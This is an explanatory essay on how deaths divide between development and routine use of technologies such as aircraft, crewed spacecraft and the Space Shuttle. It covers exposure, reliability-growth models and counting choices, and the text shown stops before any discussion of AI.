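# Deaths in development and deaths in routine use: how they split across technologies, and what that says about AI

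## How a share of deaths is counted, and why it differs from risk

A technology can kill people while engineers are still building and testing it, or after it has entered ordinary service. The split between these stages varies widely across technologies. An experimental aircraft that never enters service can kill only in testing. An airliner spends a short time in flight tests and then decades carrying the public, so most of its deaths may come in service even if the test flights were dangerous. Crewed spacecraft, rockets, aircraft and nuclear reactors have histories long enough for people to count the deaths at each stage. Artificial intelligence has a much shorter history, and it is an open question whether the older technologies offer any guide to the timing of its failures. Answering that question requires counting deaths the same way in each case, but published counts often use different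 definitions.

### The terms

The *development phase* covers design, ground testing, test flights, experimental operation and trials, until the operator declares the system ready for its intended service. *Routine use* (also called service or operation) is use for the system's intended purpose after that point, such as a scheduled flight with paying passengers. The *development share* is the number of deaths in the development phase divided by all deaths from the technology up to a stated date. If 3 of 20 deaths occurred in testing, the share is 15%.

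Some accidents matter even though nobody dies. A *major loss* is the destruction of a vehicle, a reactor core or a comparable asset, with or without deaths, such as the explosion of an uncrewed rocket over the sea. US law sets a lower threshold for aircraft. Under *Definitions* in the eCFR, the online text of US federal regulations, "substantial damage" begins roughly where an aircraft would need a major repair. The development share of major losses can be computed in the same way as that of deaths, but the two shares may differ.

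*Exposure* is the amount of activity in which an accident could happen. Two aircraft that fly 500 hours each have a combined exposure of 1,000 flight hours. For equipment that works once, such as a missile, the *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 2* counts missions or launches instead of hours. The *hazard rate* is the expected number of accidents or deaths per unit of exposure, such as one death per 100,000 flight hours.

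A *base rate* is how often an outcome occurred in a set of past cases, called the *reference class*. Forecasters use the base rate as a starting estimate for a new case. For example, if 4 of 10 earlier rocket types failed on their first launch, those ten types are the reference class, and the base rate for the next type's first launch is a 40% chance of failure.

### Why a share is not a risk

A survey of hang-gliding accidents recommended a ban on flying between 11 am and 3 pm, because 73% of the accidents happened in those hours. The BMJ's *Epidemiology for the uninitiated* uses this example to illustrate the "floating numerator", a count of cases that is not related to the number of people at risk. Most hang-glider pilots presumably fly in the middle of the day, so most accidents could happen then even if it were the safest time to fly.

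A development share invites the same mistake. It depends on how dangerous each phase was and also on how much activity each phase contained:

development share = h_d·E_d / (h_d·E_d + h_u·E_u)

Here h_d and h_u are deaths per unit of exposure in development and in use, and E_d and E_u are the amounts of exposure. The products h_d E_d and h_u E_u are the expected numbers of deaths in development and in use.

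In an invented example, an aircraft flies 1,000 test hours at one death per 1,000 hours, then 1,000,000 service hours at one death per 100,000 hours. The expected deaths are 1 in testing and 10 in service. Testing is 100 times as dangerous per hour, but it accounts for only 1 of the 11 expected deaths, or about 9%.

Dividing the development deaths by the service deaths, instead of by the total, gives (h_d/h_u) × (E_d/E_u), which in the toy case is 100 × 1/1,000, or one tenth. Testing produces more than half of the expected deaths only if the ratio of the hazard rates, h_d/h_u, is larger than the ratio of service exposure to test exposure, E_u/E_d. With a thousand service hours for every test hour, a test hour would have to be more than a thousand times as dangerous as a service hour.

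The same arithmetic applies to disease. *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine* credits Geoffrey Rose with observing that a small risk to very many people can cause more illness than a high risk to a few.

The share of deaths alone is not enough to calculate how the risk in testing compared with the risk in service. A 9% share fits the toy case, but it also fits an aircraft whose test hours were no more dangerous than its service hours and made up one eleventh of all its flying. Distinguishing the two requires the exposure in each phase, and historical records often include deaths but not hours.

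The rate h is itself the number of accidents per hour multiplied by the number of deaths per accident. If the service aircraft in the toy case carried ten times as many people, and its accidents killed ten times as many, the expected service deaths would rise from 10 to 100. The development share would fall from 9% to about 1% (1 of 101), although no flight would be more likely to crash. Test crews are usually small, so this effect tends to raise the service share of deaths wherever the finished product carries passengers.

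Finally, the formula gives expected deaths, but the historical record is only one of the outcomes that chance could have produced. If deaths in the toy case come singly and independently, a programme with one expected test death has a 37% chance (e^−1) of no test deaths and a 26% chance of two or more. With 10 service deaths, the recorded share would be 0% if there were no test deaths and at least 17% if there were two or more, even though the underlying danger is the same. Several technologies with well-documented histories have fewer than ten development deaths.

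### When the hazard rate falls with experience

The two-phase formula gives each phase a single hazard rate. In real systems, the hazard rate usually falls as people find and remove faults, which engineers call *reliability growth*. For example, if a rocket explodes because of a weak valve, later rockets can fly with a stronger one.

The early rate can be far above the later one. *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* (Cross and Vesely, 2018) reports that new launch vehicles have failed on early flights significantly more often than formal risk assessments predicted. Those assessments typically model a mature vehicle, in which tests and flight experience have eliminated many design and assembly errors. *Launch vehicle reliability growth* (Mattenberger, Leszczynski and colleagues, 2012) similarly warns against comparing rocket designs by their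 mature risk alone.

The standard model of this improvement goes back to Duane, who in 1964 plotted the cumulative failures of aircraft equipment against cumulative test time, with both axes logarithmic, and found roughly straight lines. His evidence was narrow. According to SaRS, the British Safety and Reliability Society, it came from five types of system, among them aircraft generators and a jet engine. A straight line on such a plot is a power law:

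N(t) = λt^β

N(t) is the expected number of failures by the time the system has accumulated exposure t, λ sets the scale, and β sets the rate of improvement. The hazard rate is the slope of this curve, λβt^(β−1). It stays constant if β = 1, falls if β is below 1 and rises if β is above 1. Crow put the model on a statistical footing in 1974, and the US Army's Materiel Systems Analysis Activity (AMSAA) popularised it, hence the name Crow-AMSAA. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a review of how the US military uses such models, also gives the reason why gains come early: the most frequent faults tend to show up first, and fixing them helps most. (Anyone who looks the model up should check the letters. NIST's *NHPP power law*, from the US standards institute's engineering handbook, has b for the exponent and keeps β for 1 − b.)

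The share of failures that fall in the first part of a system's life follows in two steps. The expected failures during development are λE_d^β, and the expected failures over the whole life are λE_total^β, where E_total is development and service exposure together. Divide the first by the second and λ cancels:

share of failures in development = (E_d/E_total)^β

If testing is 1% of all exposure, the share is 0.01^β. That is 1% at β = 1, where nothing improves and failures are proportional to exposure. It is 10% at β = 0.5 and about 25% at β = 0.3.

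These figures assume that people keep finding and fixing faults at the same pace throughout service. NIST's assumption for the model is instead that the failure rate stays at its last value once the improvement programme ends. If fixing stops on the day testing stops, the number of service failures is λβE_d^(β−1) × (E_total − E_d), and the share changes considerably, to 1/(1 + β(E_total/E_d − 1)).

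| β | Share of failures in the first 1% of exposure, if fixing continues through service | The same share, if fixing stops when testing ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 2% |
| 0.3 | 25% | 3% |

The right-hand column is lower because it is calculated as if nobody improves the system after testing, so it keeps failing at its end-of-test rate for the remaining 99% of its life. Airlines and space agencies do make changes after accidents in service, so the true figure for most technologies is probably between the two columns.

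The US Department of Defense handbook *Reliability Growth Management* (2011) gives historical rates of reliability growth, which equal 1 − β. They run from 0.27 to 0.64 for missiles and other one-shot systems, and from 0.23 to 0.53 for systems whose use is measured in time or distance. β therefore lies between 0.36 and 0.77, and the share in the first 1% of exposure is between 3% and 19% if fixing never stops. A β of 0.5 is ordinary, but 0.3 is below the handbook's range and is best read as an extreme case.

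### What the power law assumes

The model treats failures in separate stretches of exposure as independent random events. It also assumes that the system is complex, with many possible faults, and that there are enough opportunities to fix them for a smooth curve to describe the improvement reasonably well. Real improvement comes in jumps, when a redesigned part is installed, and the National Research Council lists the smoothness among the model's theoretical problems. The formula also gives an infinite hazard rate at zero exposure.

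The model assumes the same conditions of use from beginning to end, which is a more serious difficulty for a count by phase. The National Research Council gives the example of a system that engineers test and repair in the cold and then test in the heat. Its reliability may fall even though it has fewer faults. Conditions change in the same way when a system moves from development to service. Gentle laboratory tests can make a system look more reliable than it will be in the field. Test pilots, however, deliberately fly manoeuvres that an airline captain avoids, which tends to make an aircraft look less reliable than it will be in service.

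The curve also never levels off, which is Jones's main objection in *The abcd Reliability Growth Model*. Jones, an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center, examined 14 sets of test data and found that the final failure rate averaged 14.4% of the initial one. In several of the sets he plotted, the rate had levelled off well before the test ended. His initial rates are rough, and the one for the largest set is based on a single failure, 0.7 hours into the test. He also shows that β depends heavily on the fitting method. For that same set of 56 failures, Duane's graphical method gives a β of about 0.72 and Crow's statistical method gives 0.93. In the share formula, these values put 3.7% and 1.4% of failures, respectively, in the first 1% of exposure.

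The model also does not include deaths. Testing's share of failures equals its share of deaths only if the average failure kills as many people in testing as in service. At β = 0.5, 10% of failures happen in testing, but if the average service failure kills ten times as many people as the average test failure, only about 1% of deaths happen in testing.

For these reasons, the power law helps show how far learning can raise the early share of deaths, but it is much less useful for forecasting. The National Research Council's panel declined to support using it to predict future reliability without comprehensive validation, and expected that such validation would regularly show the models failing to predict reliability beyond the very near future.

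Reliability growth also complicates base rates. If the hazard rate has been falling, the average over a system's whole history overstates the risk of its next flight and understates the risk of a comparable new design's first flight. *Reliability growth and the caveats of averaging*, a case study of the Centaur rocket stage, makes the related point that launch vehicles change so much over the years that even a few dozen launches can rarely be treated as samples from one probability distribution. A reference class of all launches of one rocket may therefore cover several different vehicles.

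### Four choices that move any count

Even with perfect records, two careful people can calculate different development shares for the same technology. In an invented example, three test pilots die in prototypes of a military transport aircraft, and a mechanic dies when an engine breaks up during a ground run. The manufacturer then delivers the first aircraft to the air force, and four crew members die in trials before the air force declares the type ready. In service, one crash kills four people. Years later, a second crash kills eight people aboard and six on the ground, and two more passengers die of their injuries after 40 days. The total is 28 deaths.

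| Classification | Development deaths | All deaths counted | Development share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, with the boundary at the air force's declaration | 8 | 28 | 29% |
| Everyone, with the boundary at first delivery | 4 | 28 | 14% |
| Only people aboard | 7 | 21 | 33% |
| Only deaths within 30 days | 8 | 26 | 31% |
| Everyone, but the count closes before the second service crash | 8 | 12 | 67% |

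The boundary between development and routine use is the easiest choice to dispute, because the operator decides when to declare a system ready and may have reasons to do so early. NASA's "operational" label for the Space Shuttle is a well-known example. First delivery, certification by a regulator and the first paying passenger are all defensible alternatives. A test on a system already in service is hard to classify under any of these definitions, and the hardest such case is the 1986 Chernobyl accident, which happened during a test at a working power station.

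Whether ground workers and bystanders count depends partly on who kept the records. Under the eCFR's definition, an aircraft accident can happen only between the time someone boards intending to fly and the time everyone who boarded has left. A list based on that rule would leave out the mechanic in the invented example but include the six people on the ground, since the rule covers the death of any person. A count built from accident records can therefore miss development deaths in particular, because so much of development happens on test stands and in workshops. A count that adds the mechanic back should also add the hours of ground work to the exposure, or the hazard rate will be wrong.

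A count of deaths depends on how long after an accident a death is still included. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Fatality Definition/Reporting by Mode* (2015) lists the limits that applied in July 2014: 30 days for air and highway accidents, and 24 hours for railways. Under these limits, a passenger who dies of burns on the third day counts after a plane crash but not after a train crash. The cut-off hardly matters in the invented example, but it can matter a great deal when an accident releases radiation or a slow poison, because a cancer that appears 20 years later falls outside all these limits. Researchers have to estimate such deaths statistically because they cannot identify the victims.

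The end date of the count has the most predictable effect on the share. Development deaths normally stop when development ends, while service deaths continue for as long as anyone uses the technology. In the toy case of 1,000 test hours, the expected development share is 50% after 100,000 service hours, 9% after 1,000,000 and 1% after 10,000,000, even though neither phase becomes more or less dangerous. If the owner retires the aircraft after 100,000 service hours, the share stays at 50%.

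## Crewed spaceflight: one list of deaths, four different shares

Between 1961 and April 2026, eight accidents in spacecraft, or in tests for them, killed 24 astronauts, cosmonauts and test pilots. The list is short enough to check by hand, yet careful counts of nearly the same accidents can put the share of deaths that occurred in development at 11%, 29%, 45% or 88%. The result depends on whether the count includes ground tests and ground workers, and whether it treats the Space Shuttle as a test vehicle for its entire service life.

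| Accident | Date | What the crew were doing | Crew deaths | Phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure-chamber fire | March 1961 | Endurance experiment on the ground | 1 | Development |
| Apollo 1 | January 1967 | Countdown rehearsal on the launch pad | 3 | Development |
| Soyuz 1 | April 1967 | First crewed flight of a new spacecraft | 1 | Development |
| X-15 | November 1967 | Research flight in a rocket aircraft | 1 | Development |
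| Soyuz 11 | June 1971 | Returning from a space station | 3 | Routine use |
| Challenger | January 1986 | Shuttle launch | 7 | Routine use |
| Columbia | February 2003 | Shuttle re-entry | 7 | Routine use |
| SpaceShipTwo | October 2014 | Powered test flight | 1 | Development |

Seven people died in development and 17 in routine use. Development accounts for 29% of the deaths (7 of 24) but 63% of the fatal accidents (5 of 8). The two shares differ because of crew size. Apart from Apollo 1, each development accident killed one person, while each of the two lost Shuttles carried seven.

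### What happened

Valentin Bondarenko, a Soviet trainee cosmonaut, died about three weeks before the first human spaceflight, hours after a fire in an oxygen-rich chamber. According to NASA's *Significant Incidents in Human Spaceflight*, a chart of accidents and close calls, the fire started when he tossed an alcohol swab towards a waste basket and it hit the edge of a hot plate. The pressure inside the chamber held the inward-opening hatch shut for several minutes.

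The Apollo 1 fire was very similar. Three astronauts were rehearsing a countdown in a capsule full of pure oxygen when a damaged wire probably sparked. Rescuers needed almost five minutes to open the hatch. Americans did not learn of Bondarenko's death until 1986, but they had a warning of their own. An Apollo test rig had caught fire in pure oxygen in 1966, and the report on it was classified (Barth, Lilley and colleagues, 2020, *Recurring Causes of Human Spaceflight Mishaps during Flight Tests and Early Operations*).

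The Soviet Soyuz spacecraft killed someone before it carried a crew. In December 1966 an uncrewed launch attempt stopped on the pad. NASA's *Significant Incidents and Close Calls in Human Spaceflight*, a companion chart of ground and research accidents, records that the escape rocket, meant to pull the capsule away from a failing launcher, fired 27 minutes later and ignited the third stage. The explosion killed at least one person. Four months later Vladimir Komarov flew Soyuz 1, although engineers had identified more than 100 critical problems, and he died when both parachutes failed. Baking on the heat shield had damaged the parachute container, and inspectors found the same fault in Soyuz 2, which was waiting to fly.

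The Soyuz 11 crew had finished a three-week stay on Salyut 1, the first space station. As their ship separated into its modules for the return, a valve opened and the cabin lost its air, killing all three men. The capsule landed normally.

SpaceShipTwo, a rocket plane that the American company Scaled Composites built for space tourism, had two fatal accidents during development. In July 2007 a tank of nitrous oxide, the oxidiser for its engine, exploded during a ground test and killed three employees. In October 2014 the co-pilot of a test flight unlocked the movable tail at about Mach 0.8, although unlocking it was safe only above Mach 1.4. The force of the air pushed the tail up and the craft broke apart. The co-pilot died, and the pilot survived with injuries.

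### Four ways to count

| Who and what is counted | Development deaths | All deaths | Development share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew killed on spaceflights | 2 | 19 | 11% |
| Crew killed on spaceflights, in ground tests and in SpaceShipTwo | 7 | 24 | 29% |
| The same 24, plus seven ground workers | 14 | 31 | 45% |
| The same 24 crew, with the Shuttle classed as a test vehicle throughout | 21 | 24 | 88% |

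The 11% figure covers only flights that passed, or were meant to pass, an altitude of 50 miles (80 km), the US boundary of space. Its two development deaths were on Soyuz 1 and the X-15. The X-15 passed that boundary by about a kilometre, and under the international boundary of 100 km the share would be 1 of 18, or 6%. The figure excludes SpaceShipTwo, whose fatal flight was not meant to reach space, and Bondarenko and the Apollo 1 crew, who died in accidents on the ground.

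Official statistics also leave out ground tests. US law requires operators to tell their passengers how many people have died or been seriously injured on earlier flights, and the Federal Aviation Administration's *U.S. Human Space Flight Safety Record* (2024) gives the figures up to February 2024. In 400 flights, 20 people were killed or seriously injured, of whom 16 died. The four survivors were three Apollo astronauts who breathed toxic propellant fumes in 1975 and one SpaceShipTwo pilot. Apollo 1 is absent because no launch was planned that day. SpaceShipTwo is included because the FAA counts rocket-powered flights with people aboard, regardless of intended altitude. One person died in development on the X-15 and one on SpaceShipTwo, so development accounts for 2 of these 16 American deaths, or 13%.

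The FAA record also includes flight counts. SpaceShipTwo, for example, had one fatal accident in 19 powered flights. But by design, the record combines flights made before, during and after a vehicle's verification, so its totals do not show how the danger of test flights compared with that of service flights.

Leaving out ground tests makes sense when measuring the danger of flying for a passenger, but a count of development deaths has to include the Apollo 1 crew, who died inside their spacecraft while testing it less than a month before their planned launch. Adding that crew, Bondarenko and the SpaceShipTwo co-pilot raises the development share to 29%. Bondarenko is the least certain of these, because he died in a fire during what NASA calls a routine training exercise. He belongs in development because the experiment explored how a person would cope with isolation in an artificial atmosphere,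 before anyone had flown in space. Without him the share is 6 of 23, or 26%.

Five other American astronauts died between 1964 and 1967 in four crashes of training jets. Their deaths fit neither phase, because the jets were already in ordinary service and nobody aboard was testing or operating a spacecraft. In one crash a goose hit the canopy, in another the crew were trying to land in bad weather, and in a third the controls failed. The astronauts' risk came from hours flown in jets, as it does for thousands of military pilots. Counting all five as development deaths would raise the crew share from 29% to 41% (12 of 29), and counting them as service deaths would lower it to 24% (7 of 29). The count also excludes Sergei Vozovikov, a cosmonaut who drowned in 1993 while training for recovery from water, for the same reason.

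The 45% figure adds seven people who were not crew: the Soyuz pad worker killed in 1966, three technicians who died preparing the first Shuttle flight, and the three Scaled Composites employees. All seven died in development, so the choice of whom to add may bias the share upward. NASA lists two more American ground deaths, a worker struck by a high-pressure water line at launch pad 39A in May 1968 and another killed in a battery explosion in February 1972. The first counts as development because it happened five months before the first crewed Apollo flight, and the second counts as routine use because crews had already landed on the Moon four times. Including both makes the development share 15 of 33, which is still 45%. This total is less certain than the crew total, because falls during construction at launch sites would add further deaths and the December 1966 explosion may have killed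 more than one person.

The largest jump comes from reclassifying the Shuttle, which accounts for 14 of the 24 crew deaths. NASA had declared it operational before either accident. Barth and colleagues cite the board that investigated the Columbia accident, which identified the danger of calling a crewed space vehicle operational while it is still in development. If we accept that view without qualification, all 14 deaths count as development deaths, development's share rises from 29% to 88%, and only the Soyuz 11 crew died in routine use.

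If development ends when the operator declares the system ready, the development share of deaths is 29% for crew and 45% for everyone in the list. The 88% figure comes from counting the Shuttle as still in development after its operator had declared it ready. That is a reasonable judgement about how well engineers understood the Shuttle, but a consistent count would have to apply the same judgement to every other vehicle, including Soyuz.

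### Soyuz as a programme of its own

Soyuz, a single spacecraft family that has flown for almost 60 years, gives a clearer view than a list that mixes rocket planes, capsules and Shuttles. It had made 157 crewed flights by early October 2026, counting a 1983 launch attempt that ended in a fire on the pad and two ships that launched empty and brought crews home. All four crew deaths occurred on the first and tenth crewed flights, in 1967 and 1971. Nobody has died in the 147 crewed flights since.

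Counted by phase, one of the four Soyuz crew deaths (25%) came in development, or two of five (40%) if the pad worker is included. The other three, the crew of Soyuz 11, died in routine use, because they had just done what their ship was for, travelling to a space station and starting home. But all four crew deaths came in the first 6% of crewed flights, and Soyuz 11 was only the second crewed flight of a version modified to carry crews to a station. If that version is regarded as still on trial, all four deaths came in development. A death in routine use may therefore also be an early death, which a split by phase doesn't show.

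The timing is unlikely to be due to chance alone. If the two fatal flights had fallen at random among the 157, the probability of both being in the first ten would be about 0.4%. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence against chance, because the ten-flight cutoff was chosen after looking at the record. Still, a drop from two fatal flights in the first ten to none in the next 147 is what reliability growth would produce.

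The 147 flights without a fatal accident are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true risk as high as 2% per flight, so they do not show that Soyuz became safe by the standards of ordinary transport. The rockets also still failed occasionally. NASA describes a fault in April 1975 that stopped two stages from separating properly and forced an abort almost five minutes into the flight. In the 1983 fire, an escape rocket like the one that had caused the 1966 explosion pulled two cosmonauts clear seconds before the launcher blew up. In October 2018 a side booster struck the core of the rocket during ascent. Everyone aboard survived all three failures. Some of the improvement in the death record therefore came from saving crews when the rocket failed, and a count of major losses would show less improvement than a count of deaths.

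### A NASA study of early accidents

Barth and colleagues studied eight mishaps in flight tests and early operations to learn why new crewed programmes have accidents and to warn the teams preparing the next ones. The NASA Engineering and Safety Center, which does independent technical reviews within the agency, ran the study with the NASA Safety Center. Five of the mishaps were fatal: Apollo 1, Soyuz 1, the nitrogen accident that killed the Shuttle technicians, and the two SpaceShipTwo accidents. The other three killed nobody. The Skylab space station lost its meteoroid shield 63 seconds into its launch in 1973. On the first Shuttle flight in 1981, the pressure wave from booster ignition buckled a strut that supported a propellant tank. In 2007, during a parachute test for the Ares 1-X rocket, a steel rod flew out of the apparatus and struck a worker across the legs.

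The team started from the formal investigation of each mishap and listed every factor that the evidence showed had contributed to it, without separating root causes from contributing ones. They then assigned each cause to the best fit among 66 categories, reviewed the assignments together, and mapped how the causes had influenced one another. They identified 180 causes, from 8 for the Shuttle's pressure wave to 34 for Apollo 1. For the ranking, they set aside causes specific to the person or place, such as a worker's experience, and kept the 117 that an organisation could act on. Nine types of cause accounted for 75 of the 117.

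| Type of cause | Occurrences | Mishaps affected, of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate technical controls or risk management | 16 | 8 |
| Incomplete procedures | 12 | 7 |
| System design and development | 10 | 6 |
| Inadequate inspection requirements | 9 | 6 |
| Failure to learn from earlier incidents | 7 | 6 |
| Inadequate schedule controls | 6 | 5 |
| Inadequate task analysis and design | 5 | 5 |
| Organisational design | 5 | 5 |
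| Safety culture | 5 | 5 |

SpaceShipTwo is an example of the most common type. Its safety analysis omitted the possibility that a single human error could release the tail during the boost, and the pilots' handbook contained no warning about unlocking it early. The suppliers' safety sheets for nitrous oxide contained a warning about pressure shock, but the work instructions for the test that ended in the 2007 explosion did not.

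The ranking depends on how deeply investigators examined each mishap. The report on the Shuttle's pressure wave was an engineering document that did not cover organisational questions, and the one on the 2007 explosion came from a workplace-safety regulator interested in compliance. The ranking also lacks a comparison group. Programmes that avoided early accidents may have had incomplete procedures and tight schedules too, so the frequencies record what investigators found in failed cases but don't measure how much each weakness raises the risk.

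According to the study, each of the programmes "began with a tragedy or near-tragedy on the ground or during flight". People died early in Apollo, Soyuz, the Shuttle and SpaceShipTwo. For Skylab and Ares 1-X, the claim depends on near-tragedies, which are easy to find at any stage of a programme. Retired engineers and managers who reviewed the results for Barth and colleagues named 20 more anomalies that had no formal investigation report. Several of these happened well into service, such as a hydrogen leak from a Shuttle engine in 1999.

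The study cannot show what share of crewed spaceflight deaths happened during development, because it selected only early mishaps. Early accidents therefore make up 100% of its sample, and it excludes Soyuz 11, Challenger and Columbia.

It does offer some evidence on whether the causes change as a programme ages. An earlier project had coded 20 of the 34 mishap investigations in the Shuttle programme between February 2003 and May 2008, when the vehicle had been flying for more than 20 years. Six of its nine most frequent types of cause are also on the list for early accidents. Inspection requirements and organisational design were no longer on the list, which the team thought reasonable after years of operation. Poor preparation by supervisors and poor communication within teams had joined it, perhaps because the workforce was shrinking. Design problems had moved from the spacecraft to the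 ground equipment. The comparison is rough, since it compares several programmes with one and the later mishaps were mainly in ground work, but it gives little support to the idea that early accidents have distinct causes.

The reviewers went further and advised treating every mission as if it were the first. They thought an accident like Challenger or Columbia could have happened on the Shuttle's first flight in different circumstances. According to Barth and colleagues, a rupture of the propellant tank above the buckled strut would have destroyed the vehicle and killed its crew of two. If the later accidents had still happened, the development share of crew deaths would be 9 of 26, or 35%, instead of 29%.

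## The Space Shuttle: risk fell about tenfold, but the crew deaths came in service

All 14 crew deaths on the Space Shuttle came after NASA had declared it operational. The four test flights each carried two people and landed safely. Yet in a study from the programme's last year, NASA estimated the risk of losing a crew on those early flights at about one in ten, far higher than on the final flights.

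| Phase | Spaceflights | Vehicles lost | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation for the first flight, to April 1981 | 0 | 0 | 3 technicians |
| Test flights, April 1981 to July 1982 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Operational flights, November 1982 to July 2011 | 131 | 2 | 14 crew |

Development therefore accounts for 0 of the 14 crew deaths, or 3 of 17 deaths (18%) if the technicians are included. In service, one in every 66 flights ended in the loss of a shuttle. At that rate, four test flights would produce 0.06 losses on average, so having no losses in testing does not show whether the test flights were safer or more dangerous than the later ones.

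### The three accidents

On 19 March 1981, about three weeks before the first flight, technicians entered the rear compartment of the orbiter Columbia, which was full of nitrogen. Crews used the gas to keep out air and moisture during tests. According to NASA, engineers had asked to keep the nitrogen flowing while they looked for a possible leak. Managers approved this without a safety review because they did not consider it hazardous, and the technicians did not know the nitrogen was still flowing. *Tough Transitions* (System Failure Case Studies, 2011) reports that one of the men who pulled out John Bjornstad then collapsed himself. An engineer who overheard the emergency calls began switching the supply to air at 9:24, and rescuers brought out the last man, Forrest Cole, at 9:28.

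Bjornstad died on the way to hospital and Cole died 13 days later. A third technician, Nicholas Mullon, died in 1995 of long-term complications. Astronomy's *40 years since the first space shuttle mission, STS-1* counts two deaths, while Johnson's *JSC Safety and Mission Assurance Space Shuttle Program Legacy Report* (2012) counts three. Counting only deaths within 30 days would exclude Mullon and lower development's share of deaths to 2 of 16, or 13%.

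Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, on the 25th flight. A rubber seal in a joint of the right booster had failed in cold weather, and escaping flame reached the external fuel tank. Columbia was lost on 1 February 2003, on the 113th flight. Insulating foam from the tank had hit the left wing during launch and made a hole that let in hot gas during re-entry. Each accident killed seven people.

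Engineers had seen both faults before. Johnson's list of incidents includes booster-seal anomalies on 14 of the 24 flights before Challenger, starting with the second test flight, STS-2. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, call such dangers "underappreciated". In a fuller version of the paper, they explain that people knew that seals could fail in the cold and that foam could damage the orbiter, but underestimated the danger, largely because earlier flights had succeeded. Testing had exposed the seal problem about four years before the Challenger accident, but NASA kept flying with it, so the Challenger deaths came in routine use.

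### Running a late risk model backwards

In a probabilistic risk assessment, analysts list the chains of events that could destroy a vehicle, such as a fuel leak followed by a fire. They estimate the probability of each chain from test data, flight experience and judgement, then combine these probabilities into a risk for the whole flight. By 2010 NASA had a detailed model of this kind for the Shuttle, which included what engineers had learned from both accidents.

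*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) applied the late model to earlier flights. Hamlin chose flights at which the design or the known hazards had changed, adjusted the model to match the vehicle at that time, and recalculated the risk of losing the crew and vehicle. The model for STS-1, for example, had to include the original booster joints and leave out three decades of later improvements. The resulting estimates reflect the danger as engineers understood it in 2011, so they differ from what a good analyst could have calculated in 1981.

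Sources differ on the risk of the early flights. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) quotes a newspaper report from that February, which put the risk at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen. Hamlin's paper, which followed in September, put it at 1 in 12 for STS-1, according to *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015), and Benjamin and colleagues reproduce that figure. Both sets of estimates end at 1 in 90. The difference at the start may come from the ejection seats on the test flights, since the fatal scenarios that Hamlin's paper lists for STS-1 include cases in which the seats "fail to save the crew".

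The risk therefore fell by a factor of ten on the newspaper's figures and 7.5 on the paper's. The decline was uneven. Hamlin found no appreciable improvement in the first 25 flights, because nobody had addressed the main sources of risk. Benjamin and colleagues estimated that the redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40%. More improvements followed, but after NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the tank in the late 1990s, more debris struck the orbiter and the estimated risk rose by about 80%. Changes after Columbia cut it by about 35%.

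This stepwise fall in risk fits poorly with the smooth power law of reliability growth. A flight can reduce later risk only if someone notices a fault and fixes it, and NASA was collecting less information than the number of flights suggests. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes James Ehl, a NASA safety official, as saying that 28 flights had not produced 28 times as much data: "We have maybe three or four tests from the first development flights." NASA normally certified components and then stopped collecting data on them.

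The flight software depended less on accidents to improve. Orr, who worked on it, estimates that testers found about 55 potentially fatal errors before STS-1. In September 1981 the crew training for STS-2 found another when all four primary computers froze during a simulated emergency landing. The same error had been aboard STS-1, but it could have caused harm only if the engines had failed in a rare sequence. Orr cites estimates by Hamlin that the risk of a fatal software failure fell from 1 in 600 on STS-1 to 1 in 4,400 on STS-133. Simulators let people look for software faults thousands of times without risking a crew, but no simulator reproduced a cold booster joint or foam striking a wing at launch speed as faithfully.

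The retrospective figures are uncertain too. The newspaper's rates imply an expected 2.6 losses in the first 25 flights, and one occurred. If the rates were right, the chance of one loss or none was about 25%, so either NASA was somewhat lucky or the model is somewhat pessimistic. We cannot tell which from the flight record, which is also a poor independent check because the model already incorporates both accidents.

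### What a run of safe flights could show

If each flight has a probability p of disaster and the flights are independent, the probability of n safe flights in a row is (1 − p)^n. At a risk of 1 in 9 per flight, the chance of four safe test flights was (8/9)^4, or 62%. At the paper's figure of 1 in 12, it was 71%. The shuttle was therefore likely to complete its test flights without a disaster even at these levels of risk.

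The chance of 24 safe flights before Challenger was much lower, at (8/9)^9 × (9/10)^15, or about 7%. The paper's figures of 1 in 12 for the test flights and 1 in 10 from STS-5 onward give about 9%.

Before the Challenger accident, estimates of the risk ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, found that working engineers gave the higher figure and management gave the lower one. The table shows how likely the actual flight record would have been at each level of risk.

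| Risk per flight | Four safe test flights | 24 safe flights | 24 safe flights, then a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (management) | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 0.001% |
| 1 in 100 (engineers) | 96% | 79% | 0.8% |
| 1 in 9, then 1 in 10 (retrospective) | 62% | 7% | 0.7% |

The four safe test flights were only weak evidence for the engineers' risk estimate of 1 in 100 over the higher retrospective one. The chance of four safe flights was 96% under the engineers' estimate and 62% under the retrospective one. Someone who had thought the two estimates equally likely beforehand would now have given the engineers' estimate a probability of about 61%. At the 95% confidence level, four safe flights rule out only risks above 53% per flight. To show at that level that the risk was below 1 in 100, NASA would have needed 299 safe flights in a row, more than twice as many flights as the Shuttle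 ever made.

By January 1986, 24 safe flights had provided stronger but misleading evidence, favouring an estimate of 1 in 100 over the retrospective rates by 11 to 1. The loss of Challenger cancelled nearly all of that advantage. The full record of 25 flights was about equally likely under 1 in 100 and under the retrospective rates, but more than 700 times less likely under management's estimate.

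Feynman objected that people at NASA often treated surviving a known risk on one flight as a reason to take the same risk again. The arithmetic supports him for a hazard of around 10% per flight, because a crew will usually survive it several times before it kills them. Damage to a seal was also a reason for more caution, even when the flight succeeded.

### Where the estimates came from

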